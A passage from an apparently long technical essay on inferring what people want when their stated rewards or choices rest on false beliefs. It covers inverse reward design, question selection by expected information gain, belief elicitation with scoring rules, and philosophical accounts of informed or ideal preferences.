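P(w,M_b|w̃) ∝ P(w,M_b) · exp(β · w·φ̃_b) / Z(w,M_b)

Here φ̃_b stands for the features she expects from the proxy's behaviour in M_b, and Z now adds up what she expects from every proxy. This formula is derived from the original model, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not propose or test it. The table applies it to Alice's proxy, starting with equal probabilities.

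| Steps she thinks a grass cell takes | Her grass weight | Return she expects from the path | Return she expects from the short cut | Chance she writes this proxy | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 12% | 4% |
| 1 | −2 | −4 | −6 | 88% | 31% |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 88% | 31% |
| 3 | −2 | −4 | −10 | 99.8% | 35% |

The probability that she dislikes grass falls from 88% to 65%. The two middle rows remain tied because she assigns a grass cell a penalty of 3 in both, either for time alone or for time and dislike together. Proxies for other sites would not distinguish between them either, as long as she kept the same belief about grass. But if she learned the truth, she would want the robot to take the path in the second row and the short cut in the third.

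Written requests can rest on false beliefs in the same way. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a test of AI assistants, a user sees an error message about a missing Python package and asks the assistant to reinstall the package. It is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. To help, the assistant has to infer the false belief behind the request and switch environments.

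### Looking for expectations instead of a reward

If a designer holds certain false beliefs, there may be no reward function that suits both the designer and the real environment. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but who mistakes the dangerous switch for the safe one. Any reward function she would accept makes the robot press the dangerous switch. They conclude that inverse reward design cannot work in such cases, because it looks for one reward function that fits both the real environment and the one the supervisor believes in.

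The example depends on attaching the reward to pressing a switch. If the person writing the reward function could reward the safe state itself, one function would both satisfy her and lead a well-informed robot to the right switch.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method works out which states the designer may expect the robot to reach or avoid. It then looks for a plan that meets those expectations in the real environment, and asks the designer about particular states if it can't find one. In simulated grids of up to 144 cells, it asked between 1.4 and 14 questions on average and violated no expectations. A modified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 on average, but it skipped calculating the posterior, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original inverse reward design. The researchers also gave their method the designer's false beliefs as an input.

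The method in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) requires only a set of beliefs the user might hold. In the paper's example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to a museum. She may want to pass through the city centre but not say so because she thinks every route goes through it. The method lists the places that would be unavoidable under any of the candidate beliefs and asks the user about those it can't fit into one plan. On 8-by-8 grids with simulated users, it needed about three questions. It can plan a suitable route without finding out which beliefs the user holds.

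### One reward function for each environment

A designer usually has to find one reward function that works in every training environment, and fixing the robot's behaviour in one can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate proxy for each environment, then combine them:

P(w|w̃₁,…,w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · Π P(w̃ᵢ|w,M̃ᵢ)

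The product multiplies the inverse reward design likelihoods for the n environments and assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward.

In two studies, 30 people set rewards for routes on a grid and 60 did so for a robot arm working near a person and a vase. Designing a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one function for all of them, and it reduced regret in new environments by 69.8%. In a follow-up with five types of terrain, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of them, and made little difference when each contained two or all five.

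The studies do not show how well the method works when designers have false beliefs, because Ratner and colleagues showed participants the route the robot should take, and people designing rewards for the arm could simulate the result of each change. A designer with a persistent false belief would also violate the independence assumption. If Alice wrote the same proxy for two sites like her training site, the robot would count her mistake about grass twice and raise its probability that she dislikes grass from 88% to 98%.

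### If the proxy carries no news of the environment

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy. They make a different independence assumption, that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. The proxy therefore provides no information about what the agent will face beyond what the true reward provides.

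They ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe, and prove that the number is at least

(1/p) · D

For each outcome, there is some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what the agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward. If p is one in a million and D is 2.3 bits, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, because most of the outcomes a designer might name will be unattainable and she has to identify many safe alternatives. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, although a second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value.

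The assumption about the proxy would often fail for a designer like Alice, who penalises grass because she thinks it is slow. If designers are usually right about such things, her penalty is evidence that grass is slow, even for a robot that already knows she doesn't dislike grass. The assumption holds if designers' beliefs about the environment don't affect what they write, or are unrelated to the facts.

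The size of the bound also depends on what the designer knows about which outcomes are attainable. A designer who knew this could name a single safe outcome and would not need a long list of alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy after deployment, when the designer can see what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

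## Choosing questions that tell beliefs from preferences

A designer who penalises grass in a robot's reward function may dislike grass, or she may think it slows the robot down. Asking her for more reward functions for the same site won't show which explanation is right. The observer needs to ask a question for which the two explanations predict different choices. People tire of questions, so researchers try to calculate in advance which ones will be most useful.

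### Expected information gain

The usual measure is expected information gain, also called mutual information. The observer lists the candidate explanations c, with their current probabilities, and works out how likely each answer to a question would be under each candidate. The gain from the question is then

H(answer) − Σ P(c) · H(answer|c)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. For a choice between two options, it is 1 bit if both are equally likely, 0.84 bits if one has a 73% chance, and 0.01 bits if one has a 99.9% chance. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the right explanation, because the agent's choices are noisy.

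Leaving out the second term can lead to useless questions. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) compared rules for deciding where on a grid an expert should start a demonstration, so that a program could learn the penalties for mud, water and lava. One earlier rule picked the start from which the expert's actions were hardest to predict. On one grid it always picked a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there have the same result, so the expert acts at random and the demonstration reveals nothing. Expected information gain is zero for that square, and the program learned more with this measure than with any of the simpler rules. The expert knew how the grid worked, so only the rewards were in doubt.

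### Two ways to settle the café

In the café example, B is worth 1. Three agents have different beliefs (p) and utilities (u), but pu is 2 for each of them, so they all head for A 73% of the time.

One probe is to assure all three agents that A is open today. If they fully believe this, p becomes 1 for each of them, and their choices depend only on u. Comparing clips with a common end state also removes the effect of beliefs.

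Another probe adds a bonus worth 2, which the agent gets only if it goes to A and finds it open. Heading for A is then worth p(u + 2) = 2 + 2p, since pu = 2, so the choices depend only on p. The table gives the share choosing A and the expected gain from one visit if all three agents are equally likely beforehand.

| Probe | p = 1, u = 2 | p = 0.5, u = 4 | p = 0.25, u = 8 | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
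| Watch the same choice again | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Bonus of 2 for going to A, open or not | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Bonus of 2 only if A is open | 95% | 88% | 82% | 0.02 bits |
| The same bonus, with B made worth 3 | 73% | 50% | 38% | 0.06 bits |
| Believed assurance that A is open | 73% | 95% | 99.9% | 0.11 bits |
| The same assurance, with B made worth 3 | 27% | 73% | 99% | 0.34 bits |

Making B more attractive roughly triples the gain from either probe, because an agent that is nearly undecided responds more strongly than one that is already very likely to choose A. Even the best probe in the table has to be repeated, because identifying one of three equally likely agents takes 1.58 bits, which is more than one use of the probe provides.

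With the bonus, the agent does not need to trust an announcement about A, but it must believe that it will get the bonus. The observer must also know how much the agent values the bonus. If that value is an unknown k, the choices reveal only the product pk, and the observer again cannot separate belief from preference. Two extra meals at B would be a sensible bonus because B's value is already known, as long as the agent values each extra meal at 1 whether or not A is open.

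### What the question should be about

An observer who wants to know what the agent values might count only the information about u. This can go wrong in two ways.

The first mistake is to fix the agent's belief in advance. All three agents in the table choose A 73% of the time, so watching the ordinary choice again can't tell them apart. But suppose the observer assumes that the agent knows A's true chance of being open, 25%. The observer would then expect the agent to choose A 38%, 50% or 73% of the time if u is 2, 4 or 8, and would calculate that each visit provides 0.06 bits. The observer will therefore keep watching this choice and grow surer each time that u is 8.

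The other mistake is to treat the belief as unknown but look only one answer ahead. Suppose p is 0.25 or 1, u is 2 or 8, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Question | Gain about u from one answer | Gain about p and u together from one answer | Gain about u from endless answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary choice between A and B | 0.09 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Bonus of 2 only if A is open, with B made worth 3 | 0.05 bits | 0.41 bits | 1 bit |

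If the observer counts only how much the next answer reveals about u, the ordinary choice looks better. But half the time, even repeating it forever would leave two combinations tied (p = 1 with u = 2, and p = 0.25 with u = 8). The bonus separates all four combinations, and an observer who counts information about p and u jointly would choose it from the start. Recalculating after each answer also helps, because the ordinary choice stops looking useful once the tie appears, but an observer who has to write the whole questionnaire in advance can't do this.

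Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, show how much the best experiment can depend on the target. In their example, an experimenter divides a fixed effort between measuring two unrelated quantities, θ and η, and spends a share d on θ. If the noise has variance σ², the gain about θ alone is

½ · log(1 + d²/σ²)

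The information gained about θ is greatest when all the effort goes to measuring θ. With σ² = 0.01, that design yields 3.3 bits about θ and none about η. An even split yields 2.35 bits about each, the highest total. Feng and Marzouk would choose the first design if only θ mattered. Ignoring η does no harm here because each quantity has its own measurement, but in the café a single choice depends on both belief and utility.

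Simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) give an example of neglecting part of a model. When the options were easy to tell apart, questions chosen by mutual information did worse than random ones. The mutual-information questions did less to keep the program's model of the human–robot system accurate, and the program needed that model to turn preferences into workable policies. Another selection rule, boundary lookahead, kept its advantage.

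An observer who wants to correct someone's beliefs only needs to learn what she would choose once they were corrected. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains how to measure the gain about any function of the unknowns. For the café, a suitable function is the advantage A would have at its true chance of being open, 0.25u − 1, because it determines the corrected choice. Agents who value A at 20 and at 40 would choose it 98% and 99.99% of the time after correction, so there is little point in asking questions to tell them apart. The agent's belief is then a nuisance parameter, which the observer has to average over but doesn't want to know for its own sake. Fixing it at a single value would repeat the first mistake. Since the corrected choice here depends only on u, the observer also has to count the gain over the whole series of questions to avoid the second mistake.

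### When the agent may not trust the assurance

The assurance worked because the agent fully believed it. Suppose instead that the agent moves only a fraction t of the way from its old belief p to certainty. Its new belief is then p + t(1 − p), and heading for A is worth 2 + t(u − 2). An observer who doesn't know t can't work out u.

| Prior belief, utility and trust | Share before | Share after the assurance | Share once corrected to 0.25 | Share with a bonus of 2 if A is open |
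| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 2/3, u = 3, t = 1 | 73% | 88% | 44% | 91% |
| p = 1/2, u = 4, t = 1/2 | 73% | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| p = 1/3, u = 6, t = 1/4 | 73% | 88% | 62% | 84% |

These agents behave identically before and after the assurance, but they would choose differently if they learned the true chance and believed it. An observer who assumes full trust will conclude that u is 3 in every case, and will underestimate how much the sceptical agents want to go to A.

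The bonus distinguishes the three, so combining it with the assurance reveals belief, utility and trust. But the differences are small, and telling 91% from 88% reliably would take about a thousand visits. It may be easier to let the agent see A's open door for itself, or to measure its trust first with assurances about a café whose worth to the agent is known. The second method assumes that the agent trusts the speaker equally about both cafés. Anyone who tries to correct people by informing them has the same difficulty.

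### Asking for the belief itself

An observer can also ask the agent how likely A is to be open. If the agent says 50% and the observer knows that pu is 2, then u is 4. Economists usually pay people for accuracy to give them a reason to think about the question and answer honestly.

A scoring rule sets the payment. Under the popular quadratic rule, a person who reports probability q receives

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it does not

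Someone who thinks the chance is 50% and says so receives 0.75 for certain. If she says 80%, she receives 0.96 or 0.36, an average of 0.66. A rule is called proper if someone who cares only about her average payment does best by reporting her true belief, as she does here.

But people also care about risk, and may have other reasons to care whether the event happens. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that under the standard proper rules, people who dislike risk report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. They also prove that someone who gains if the event happens will report a lower probability than she would without that stake, because a low report pays more if the event doesn't happen and so insures her against that outcome.

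Suppose a woman counts only the money from the experiment, and each doubling of it is worth the same to her. If she believes that A has a 25% chance of being open and has no stake in it, she reports 34%. If she believes the chance is 50% but will receive an extra 1 if A is open, she reports 36%. An observer who treated these reports as her beliefs, and knew that pu was 2, would infer a utility just under 6 both times, but the correct utility is 8 in the first case and 4 in the second.

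Armantier and Treich tested their predictions by asking people about rolls of two ten-sided dice, where the true probabilities are known. Having a stake in an event significantly lowered the probabilities people reported for it. When people could also bet on an event, those who bet more gave more biased reports. Larger payments for accuracy increased the bias, so raising the payment is not a reliable way to reduce it. Unpaid reports were less biased but noisier.

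One alternative is to reward people with chances of winning a fixed prize instead of with money. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes this as a way to elicit exact probabilities from people who dislike risk. Expected utility rises in proportion to the chance of winning, so a person's attitude to risk no longer matters. But *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) explains that lotteries reveal a person's probability for an event only if the person has no other stake in it.

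We can see why by letting the prize be worth v₁ to her if the event happens and v₀ if it does not. With a quadratic score, her best report is

q = p·v₁ / (p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀)

If the woman whose husband may recover from paralysis believes he has a 50% chance, but money is worth nine times as much to her if he recovers, she will report 90%. The same trade-off between probability and utility made her insurance decision ambiguous. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents an experimental design for such cases. The design requires the person to satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

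Paying people to report their beliefs can also change the behaviour the observer wants to interpret. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues point out that people who receive money both for their decisions and for accurate predictions can use one to hedge against the other. Pęski and Stewart (2024), in *Non-distortionary belief elicitation*, ask which questions an experimenter can pay people to answer without distorting their original decision.

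The wording of a question can change what the agent chooses, as the café example shows. Suppose the agent with p = 0.5 and u = 4 has to report the chance that the café it is heading for will be open, and receives a quadratic score in which each point is worth as much to it as a meal at B. It can earn 1 point for certain by going to B and answering 100%, but it expects only 0.75 if it goes to A. This makes B more attractive, so the agent chooses A 68% of the time instead of 73%. Asking about A wherever the agent goes avoids this, because the expected score is then the same for both choices.

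### Letting a designer choose between reward functions

*Inverse Reward Design* interprets a single reward function that the designer wrote. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) instead gives the designer a series of small choices. The robot offers a few reward functions, and she picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The robot then updates its probabilities and chooses the next set.

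In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She writes a reward function that penalises stops and price. In training, it selects the best available flight, a $7 non-stop one, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The active method offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Neither flight is the one she wants, so she would never have revealed this by designing a reward function for the best flight.

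The researchers tried two kinds of question:

- **Discrete queries** offer a fixed set of complete reward functions.
- **Feature queries** ask the designer to set the weights of a few features, such as price, while the program holds the other weights at values it has chosen.

The program selects the question with the highest expected information gain about the true reward function. Each question is a set of five reward functions from a pool of 100. Checking every possible set would take about 75 million calculations, so the program builds a set one function at a time, which takes about 500. This method worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets.

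In the tests, simulated designers each answered 20 questions. The tasks involved flights with 20 features and a grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Actively chosen sets did much better than random ones. Large sets were more useful at first, when the program still had to find out which behaviour was best.

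When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the program assumed that each feature counted separately, it became confident but still chose poorly in new environments. When the researchers let it consider combinations, it could learn them from questions about simple reward functions. Leaving false beliefs out of the model could cause a similar failure, because choosing better questions doesn't help if the model doesn't include the right explanation.

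*Active Inverse Reward Design* assumes that the designer knows how the robot will behave under each reward function. The answers to its questions therefore could not distinguish a designer who dislikes grass, at −2 per cell, from one who wrongly thinks each grass cell takes three steps to cross.

A better question would state the travel times. The observer could ask whether she prefers a two-step route over two grass cells or a four-step route over dirt. Assuming she believes the stated times, she will choose the grass route 88% of the time if she only thought grass was slow, and 12% of the time if she dislikes grass. The expected information gain is 0.47 bits per answer.

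### Changing the scene

Recent methods also choose the environment in which people compare behaviour. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a program samples several reward functions that fit the person's answers so far and plans the best route under each one. It calculates the expected information gain for every pair of routes. It then repeats this in imagined environments, such as one with gravel in place of grass, and shows the person the most informative pair.

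In simulations, the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.91 to 0.998, depending on the task. Removing either the imagined environments or the sampled reward functions made learning slower or less accurate. In a study of 25 people who answered six questions per task, the median correlation was 0.97 for moving a robot arm over a table and 0.78 for planning delivery routes. The better of two rival methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the table task was not statistically significant.

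CRED infers rewards and assumes that people understand what they see. Its delivery task shows how a belief can be mistaken for a preference. Tung and colleagues told participants that routes over grass might use more energy, and counted a dislike of grass as part of the true reward. A participant who avoided grass for that reason was acting on a belief about energy. A reward function learned from that participant's answers would still penalise crossing grass, even if a new robot could do so efficiently.

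Designed environments could help separate an agent's beliefs from her preferences. A program could show her the same stretch of grass with different stated energy requirements and check whether her choices changed. To select such a scene, the program would have to include her beliefs about energy among the unknowns when it calculated the gain.

### Directing attention

A person may also give a misleading answer because she overlooked something. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot uses her demonstrations to identify which features she seems to have neglected. It discards what it had inferred about those features, asks her to compare movements that differ in them, and explains what she should look at.

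The model multiplies the weight of each feature by an attention factor, so that the score of a movement is

Σ βᵢ · wᵢ · φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the movement, wᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is zero if she ignores it. If βᵢ = 0 for distance from people, we can't tell from her choices whether she minds the robot coming close.

In simulations, discarding the misleading inferences improved the robot's performance by 13% after five questions, compared with standard active learning. Merker and colleagues also tried keeping those inferences and aiming questions at the neglected features, which worked less well. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting point and the explanations each improved the results, and they worked better together. The researchers gave the robot the task's goals and told it which feature had been neglected, so the study did not test whether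 it could learn this itself.

This method assumes, rather than infers, which features the person considers. When the robot gives an explanation, the model assumes that she considers only the features it mentioned; otherwise, it assumes that she considers every feature equally. If she considers other features despite the explanation, the robot will attribute their effect to the ones it mentioned.

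The instruction can also hide trade-offs. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers no longer showed how that feature compared with the others. One participant said she wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature the robot had named.

### Paying agents to behave differently

The bonus in the café is a small example of a more general method. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an observer offers payments for particular actions in particular places, chosen so that different types of agent will respond differently. The observer minimises

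H(type|observations) + λ · cost

The first term is the uncertainty about the agent's type that the observer expects to remain after watching the agent, and λ sets how strongly the observer wants to avoid spending money.

The researchers tested this with five types of agent on a 10-by-10 grid. The types differed in how often their moves went astray, how much they valued two kinds of target, and how much they disliked delay. The observer saw them only through imperfect sensors. Without payments, the observer's remaining uncertainty about an agent's type was 2.05 bits, close to the 2.32 bits of a random guess. Well-chosen payments reduced it to 0.87 bits.

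The method can infer differences in dynamics as well as in rewards, but the observer must start with a complete list of types. The experiment also did not include false beliefs, because each agent knew how its own moves worked.

The same approach could be extended to them by adding types whose internal dynamics differ from the real ones. An agent that wrongly thought its moves often went astray would plan as if they did, but the observer would see the moves succeed. A payment for reaching a target along a narrow path would attract an agent that trusted its steering more than one that did not, even if both valued the target equally. As with the café bonus, the observer would need to know in advance what the payment was worth to each agent, though Wei, Shi and colleagues' model allows that value to differ between types.

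## Working out what the agent would prefer with true beliefs

Once an observer knows what an agent might believe and want, and how probable each combination is, they can calculate what the agent would choose with better beliefs. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the combinations of beliefs and reward function that fit the agent's past choices, with the probability of each.
2. In each combination, replace the false beliefs and leave the reward function alone.
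3. Work out what an agent with the new beliefs and the old reward function would choose.
4. Average the results, weighting each combination by its probability from the first step.

In symbols, the probability that the corrected agent would choose option c is

P(c) = Σ P(b,R|data) · P(c|b\*,R)

The sum is over combinations of beliefs b and reward function R, and b\* stands for the replacement beliefs. The agent's original beliefs appear only in the first factor, because they explain its past choices. An observer who used b\* there too would assume that the agent had known the truth all along.

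In longer tasks, the third step requires planning again from scratch. For the judge who thought the corridor wrapped around, the observer has to recalculate what each final cell is worth when the corridor has solid ends. The judge would then usually prefer the clip she had rejected, even though her reward function is the same.

### Correcting every candidate

Correcting only the most probable combination can give different advice, though it may seem simpler. In the café example, suppose that café B is worth 1 to the agent, that café A is really open a quarter of the time, and that the observer has narrowed the possibilities to two.

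| Candidate | Probability | Share choosing A now | Expected worth of A after correction | Share choosing A after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain that A is open, values it at 2 | 60% | 73% | 0.5 | 38% |
| Thinks A is open 25% of the time, values it at 8 | 40% | 73% | 2 | 73% |
| Average | | 73% | 1.1 | 52% |

An observer who corrected only the first candidate would recommend B. But A is worth slightly more on average, because the agent would lose 1 if wrongly sent to B and only 0.5 if wrongly sent to A. Finding out which candidate is right would be better still, because the agent could then go to the better café in either case, for an average of 1.4.

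The 52% is a forecast made without knowing whether the agent would choose A 38% or 73% of the time, so it is not anyone's preference.

The advice also depends on the unit of measurement. The values in the table are scaled so that a meal at B is worth the same to both candidates. If the observer instead scaled them so that a meal at A was worth 1 to both, B would be worth 0.5 to the first candidate and 0.125 to the second, a weighted average of 0.35. Heading for A would be worth 0.25 after correction, so the observer would now recommend B. The observer can't tell from choices which unit is right, because multiplying all of a candidate's values by the same number and dividing β by that number leaves its behaviour unchanged. The 52% forecast doesn't have this problem, because a probability of choosing A has no unit.

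### Which beliefs to replace, and with what

Correcting one false belief and leaving another can be worse than correcting neither. Suppose a patient values recovery at 10 and each day of nausea at −1. She thinks a medicine will raise her chance of recovery by 30 percentage points and cause one day of nausea, so she values it at 3 − 1 = 2 and wants it. In fact it raises her chance by 50 points and causes four days of nausea, so it is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and she is right to want it. If the observer corrects only her belief about nausea, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she would refuse the medicine if she knew the facts.

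An agent can also have false beliefs about itself. The Naive agents in the restaurant grid expected to walk past the donuts and then gave in. If the observer replaces that belief with a true one, a Naive agent becomes a Sophisticated one and takes the long way round. It is still just as impatient, because the observer has changed only its belief about itself.

The observer also has to choose between replacing a belief with the truth and replacing it with the best available evidence. Suppose A happens to be closed today, but nobody can know this in advance. Even an agent who values A at 8 should go to B given the truth, but the same agent should head for A given the best evidence, which is a 25% chance that A is open. The truth is useful for judging afterwards how a choice turned out, but it is a poor basis for advice. A homeowner who knew that her house would not burn down this year would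 not insure it, yet insurance can be sensible for someone who can't know that. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, similarly asks for a list of likely future scenarios with reasonable probabilities, chosen in light of the best information available.

Sometimes the observer has to correct both a belief and the process that produced it. The simulated forager thought that food appeared and disappeared faster than it did. If the observer corrects only the forager's current belief about whether a box is full, that belief will drift towards 67% when the forager goes a long time without looking. The forager's assumed rates imply that the box is full 67% of the time in the long run, but the true figure is 75%. To predict the forager's choices over a longer period, the observer has to correct the assumed rates.

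But correcting the process doesn't undo the false beliefs it has already produced, so the observer also has to rerun the agent's past evidence through the corrected version. If the agent reasoned well from an unlucky sample, its process isn't faulty, and the observer only has to replace the false belief.

### Derived and basic wants

Some of an agent's wants can change even when its reward function stays fixed. In an example of Harsanyi's, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment, but medicine A is better. He wants B only because he wants to recover, so once the observer corrects his belief, the model should predict that he wants A.

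De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that most human values depend on more basic ones in this way, and offers a formula for the total value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o,xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o,x) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's beliefs, to what they can expect from some other outcome x. Its simplest version reduces to

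Impact(o,x) = [P(x|o) − P(x|¬o)] · [V(x) − V(¬x)]

The symbol ¬ means "not". The first bracket is how much o changes the probability of x, and the second is how much the person would rather have x than not.

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 20 to her and the sore arm from the injection is worth −1. The table shows how much she would value the vaccine under each of three beliefs.

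| What she believes | Flu risk without the vaccine | Flu risk with it | Impact | Total value of the vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vaccine protects her | 30% | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| The vaccine causes flu | 30% | 40% | −2 | −3 |
| She is already immune | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |

If the first belief is true, correcting someone who holds the second raises the value of the vaccine from −3 to 3 but doesn't change how much she minds the flu or the sore arm.

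The probabilities have to describe what the vaccine causes. If careful people are more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to catch the flu, vaccinated people will catch the flu less often even if the vaccine does nothing. De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces each ordinary conditional probability with the probability that x would happen if someone brought o about.

The method requires the observer's reward function to contain only basic wants. De Font-Reaulx warns that an inverse reinforcement learning program may infer from Miriam's choice of the vaccine that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. The same program would infer that a woman who refuses the vaccine dislikes being vaccinated. Correcting her belief about flu would then leave her predicted choice unchanged.

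Knowing the basic wants also lets an observer predict wants that the person has never shown. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a total stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens his health. An observer correcting for false beliefs needs such predictions, because someone with new beliefs may want things they had never considered, as Ron would want medicine A.

A derived want can turn into a basic one. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who learns mathematics as a tool and comes to enjoy it for its own sake. If she discovered that engineers no longer needed mathematics, an observer who still thought she valued it only as a tool would wrongly predict that she would give it up. Harsanyi calls this change transmutation and thinks it can lead people astray. Some people first want money for what it can buy, then let making money push aside activities they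 would value more if they thought it through.

### Three accounts of ideal preference

If someone loves money for its own sake, correcting their beliefs about what it can buy won't remove that love, so their corrected preference still includes it. Harsanyi thinks their true preference may not include it, because by "true" he means ideal, and an ideal preference can also differ from the present one in what the person wants for its own sake.

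Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Ron's case, the informed and corrected preferences are the same. But Harsanyi also requires preferences to be genuine, which excludes compulsions, such as constant hand-washing, and tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable. In another of his examples, Jack, a heavy smoker, decides after careful thought that the pleasure isn't worth the risk but keeps smoking. Harsanyi counts quitting as Jack's real preference, especially if he seeks medical help. Jack has no false belief to correct, so a model that changed only his beliefs would still predict that he smokes.

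In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. It consists of repeatedly and vividly presenting someone with relevant information at appropriate times, without swaying them through anyone's prestige, reward or punishment, or value-laden language. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not. The test applies even to things that people want for their own sake, so it can change the reward function.

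Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that the most stubborn desires pass Brandt's test most easily. An alcoholic may keep drinking after losing his job and family, even though he fully understands what drinking has done to him. Brandt would have to call his desire to drink rational, and he accepted that some desires learned early in life would count as rational simply because nothing could remove them. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that information neither weakens nor strengthens. That seems better to me than calling them rational, since their persistence shows only that a lack of information isn't what sustains them.

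The philosopher Peter Railton imagines a fully informed version of a person as an adviser, and asks what this adviser would want the actual person to want, given the actual person's situation. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains that asking what the adviser would want for himself can give the wrong answer. If the adviser had tasted many fine wines, he might want an expensive bottle, but the actual person would barely notice the difference between it and a cheap one. Under Railton's approach, the adviser can recommend the cheap bottle while preferring the expensive one himself.

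Shemmer replies that the adviser needs some standard for turning his own wants into advice. He might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, but that wouldn't show that hard work was good for his actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, and the account is supposed to define well-being.

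### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that a person's wants determine what is good for her should look beyond her actual wants. He argues that putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, improving someone's wants seems to assume that something other than her wants already determines what is good for her.

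Sobel (2009) argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that idealising an agent improves her picture of her options. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them cleanse their palate between samples and varies the order, and can do this without knowing the answer beforehand. Similarly, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. According to Sobel, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so we have a reason to ask what she would want if she pictured it accurately.

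This is a good argument for replacing false beliefs, but it less clearly justifies changing what someone wants for its own sake. Sobel discusses a narrower view, held by Donald Hubin, in which only a person's actual basic wants have authority, and information helps to find out what would satisfy them. This view is close to the idea of a corrected preference.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel had earlier attacked the idea of a fully informed adviser. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considers how an adviser could learn what every life open to a person would be like. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines the two methods he examines:

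- The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But some experiences are possible only for someone who hasn't had others. After many kisses, nobody can find out what a different first kiss would have been like.
- The adviser could forget each life before starting the next. But the judgements made during different lives may conflict, and it is unclear how to combine them.

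In 1995, Connie Rosati made the related objection that comparing lives fairly would require the adviser to see them from conflicting points of view at the same time, which is impossible. She also doubted that such an adviser would have any authority. As Shemmer reports, a person might reasonably say that someone so changed by information was "not really her". Don Loeb added the practical objections that learning enough would take many lifetimes and that each new piece of information might change the verdict. Using only current scientific knowledge would make what is good for a person depend on the date.

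Several replies lower the standard the adviser must meet. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, a requirement no method of moral judgement could satisfy. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it without living it. If informed versions of a person would disagree about which of two lives is better for her, one could also accept that neither is. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to Rosati's worry about authority by arguing that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be already help motivate her, so an adviser can take them into account.

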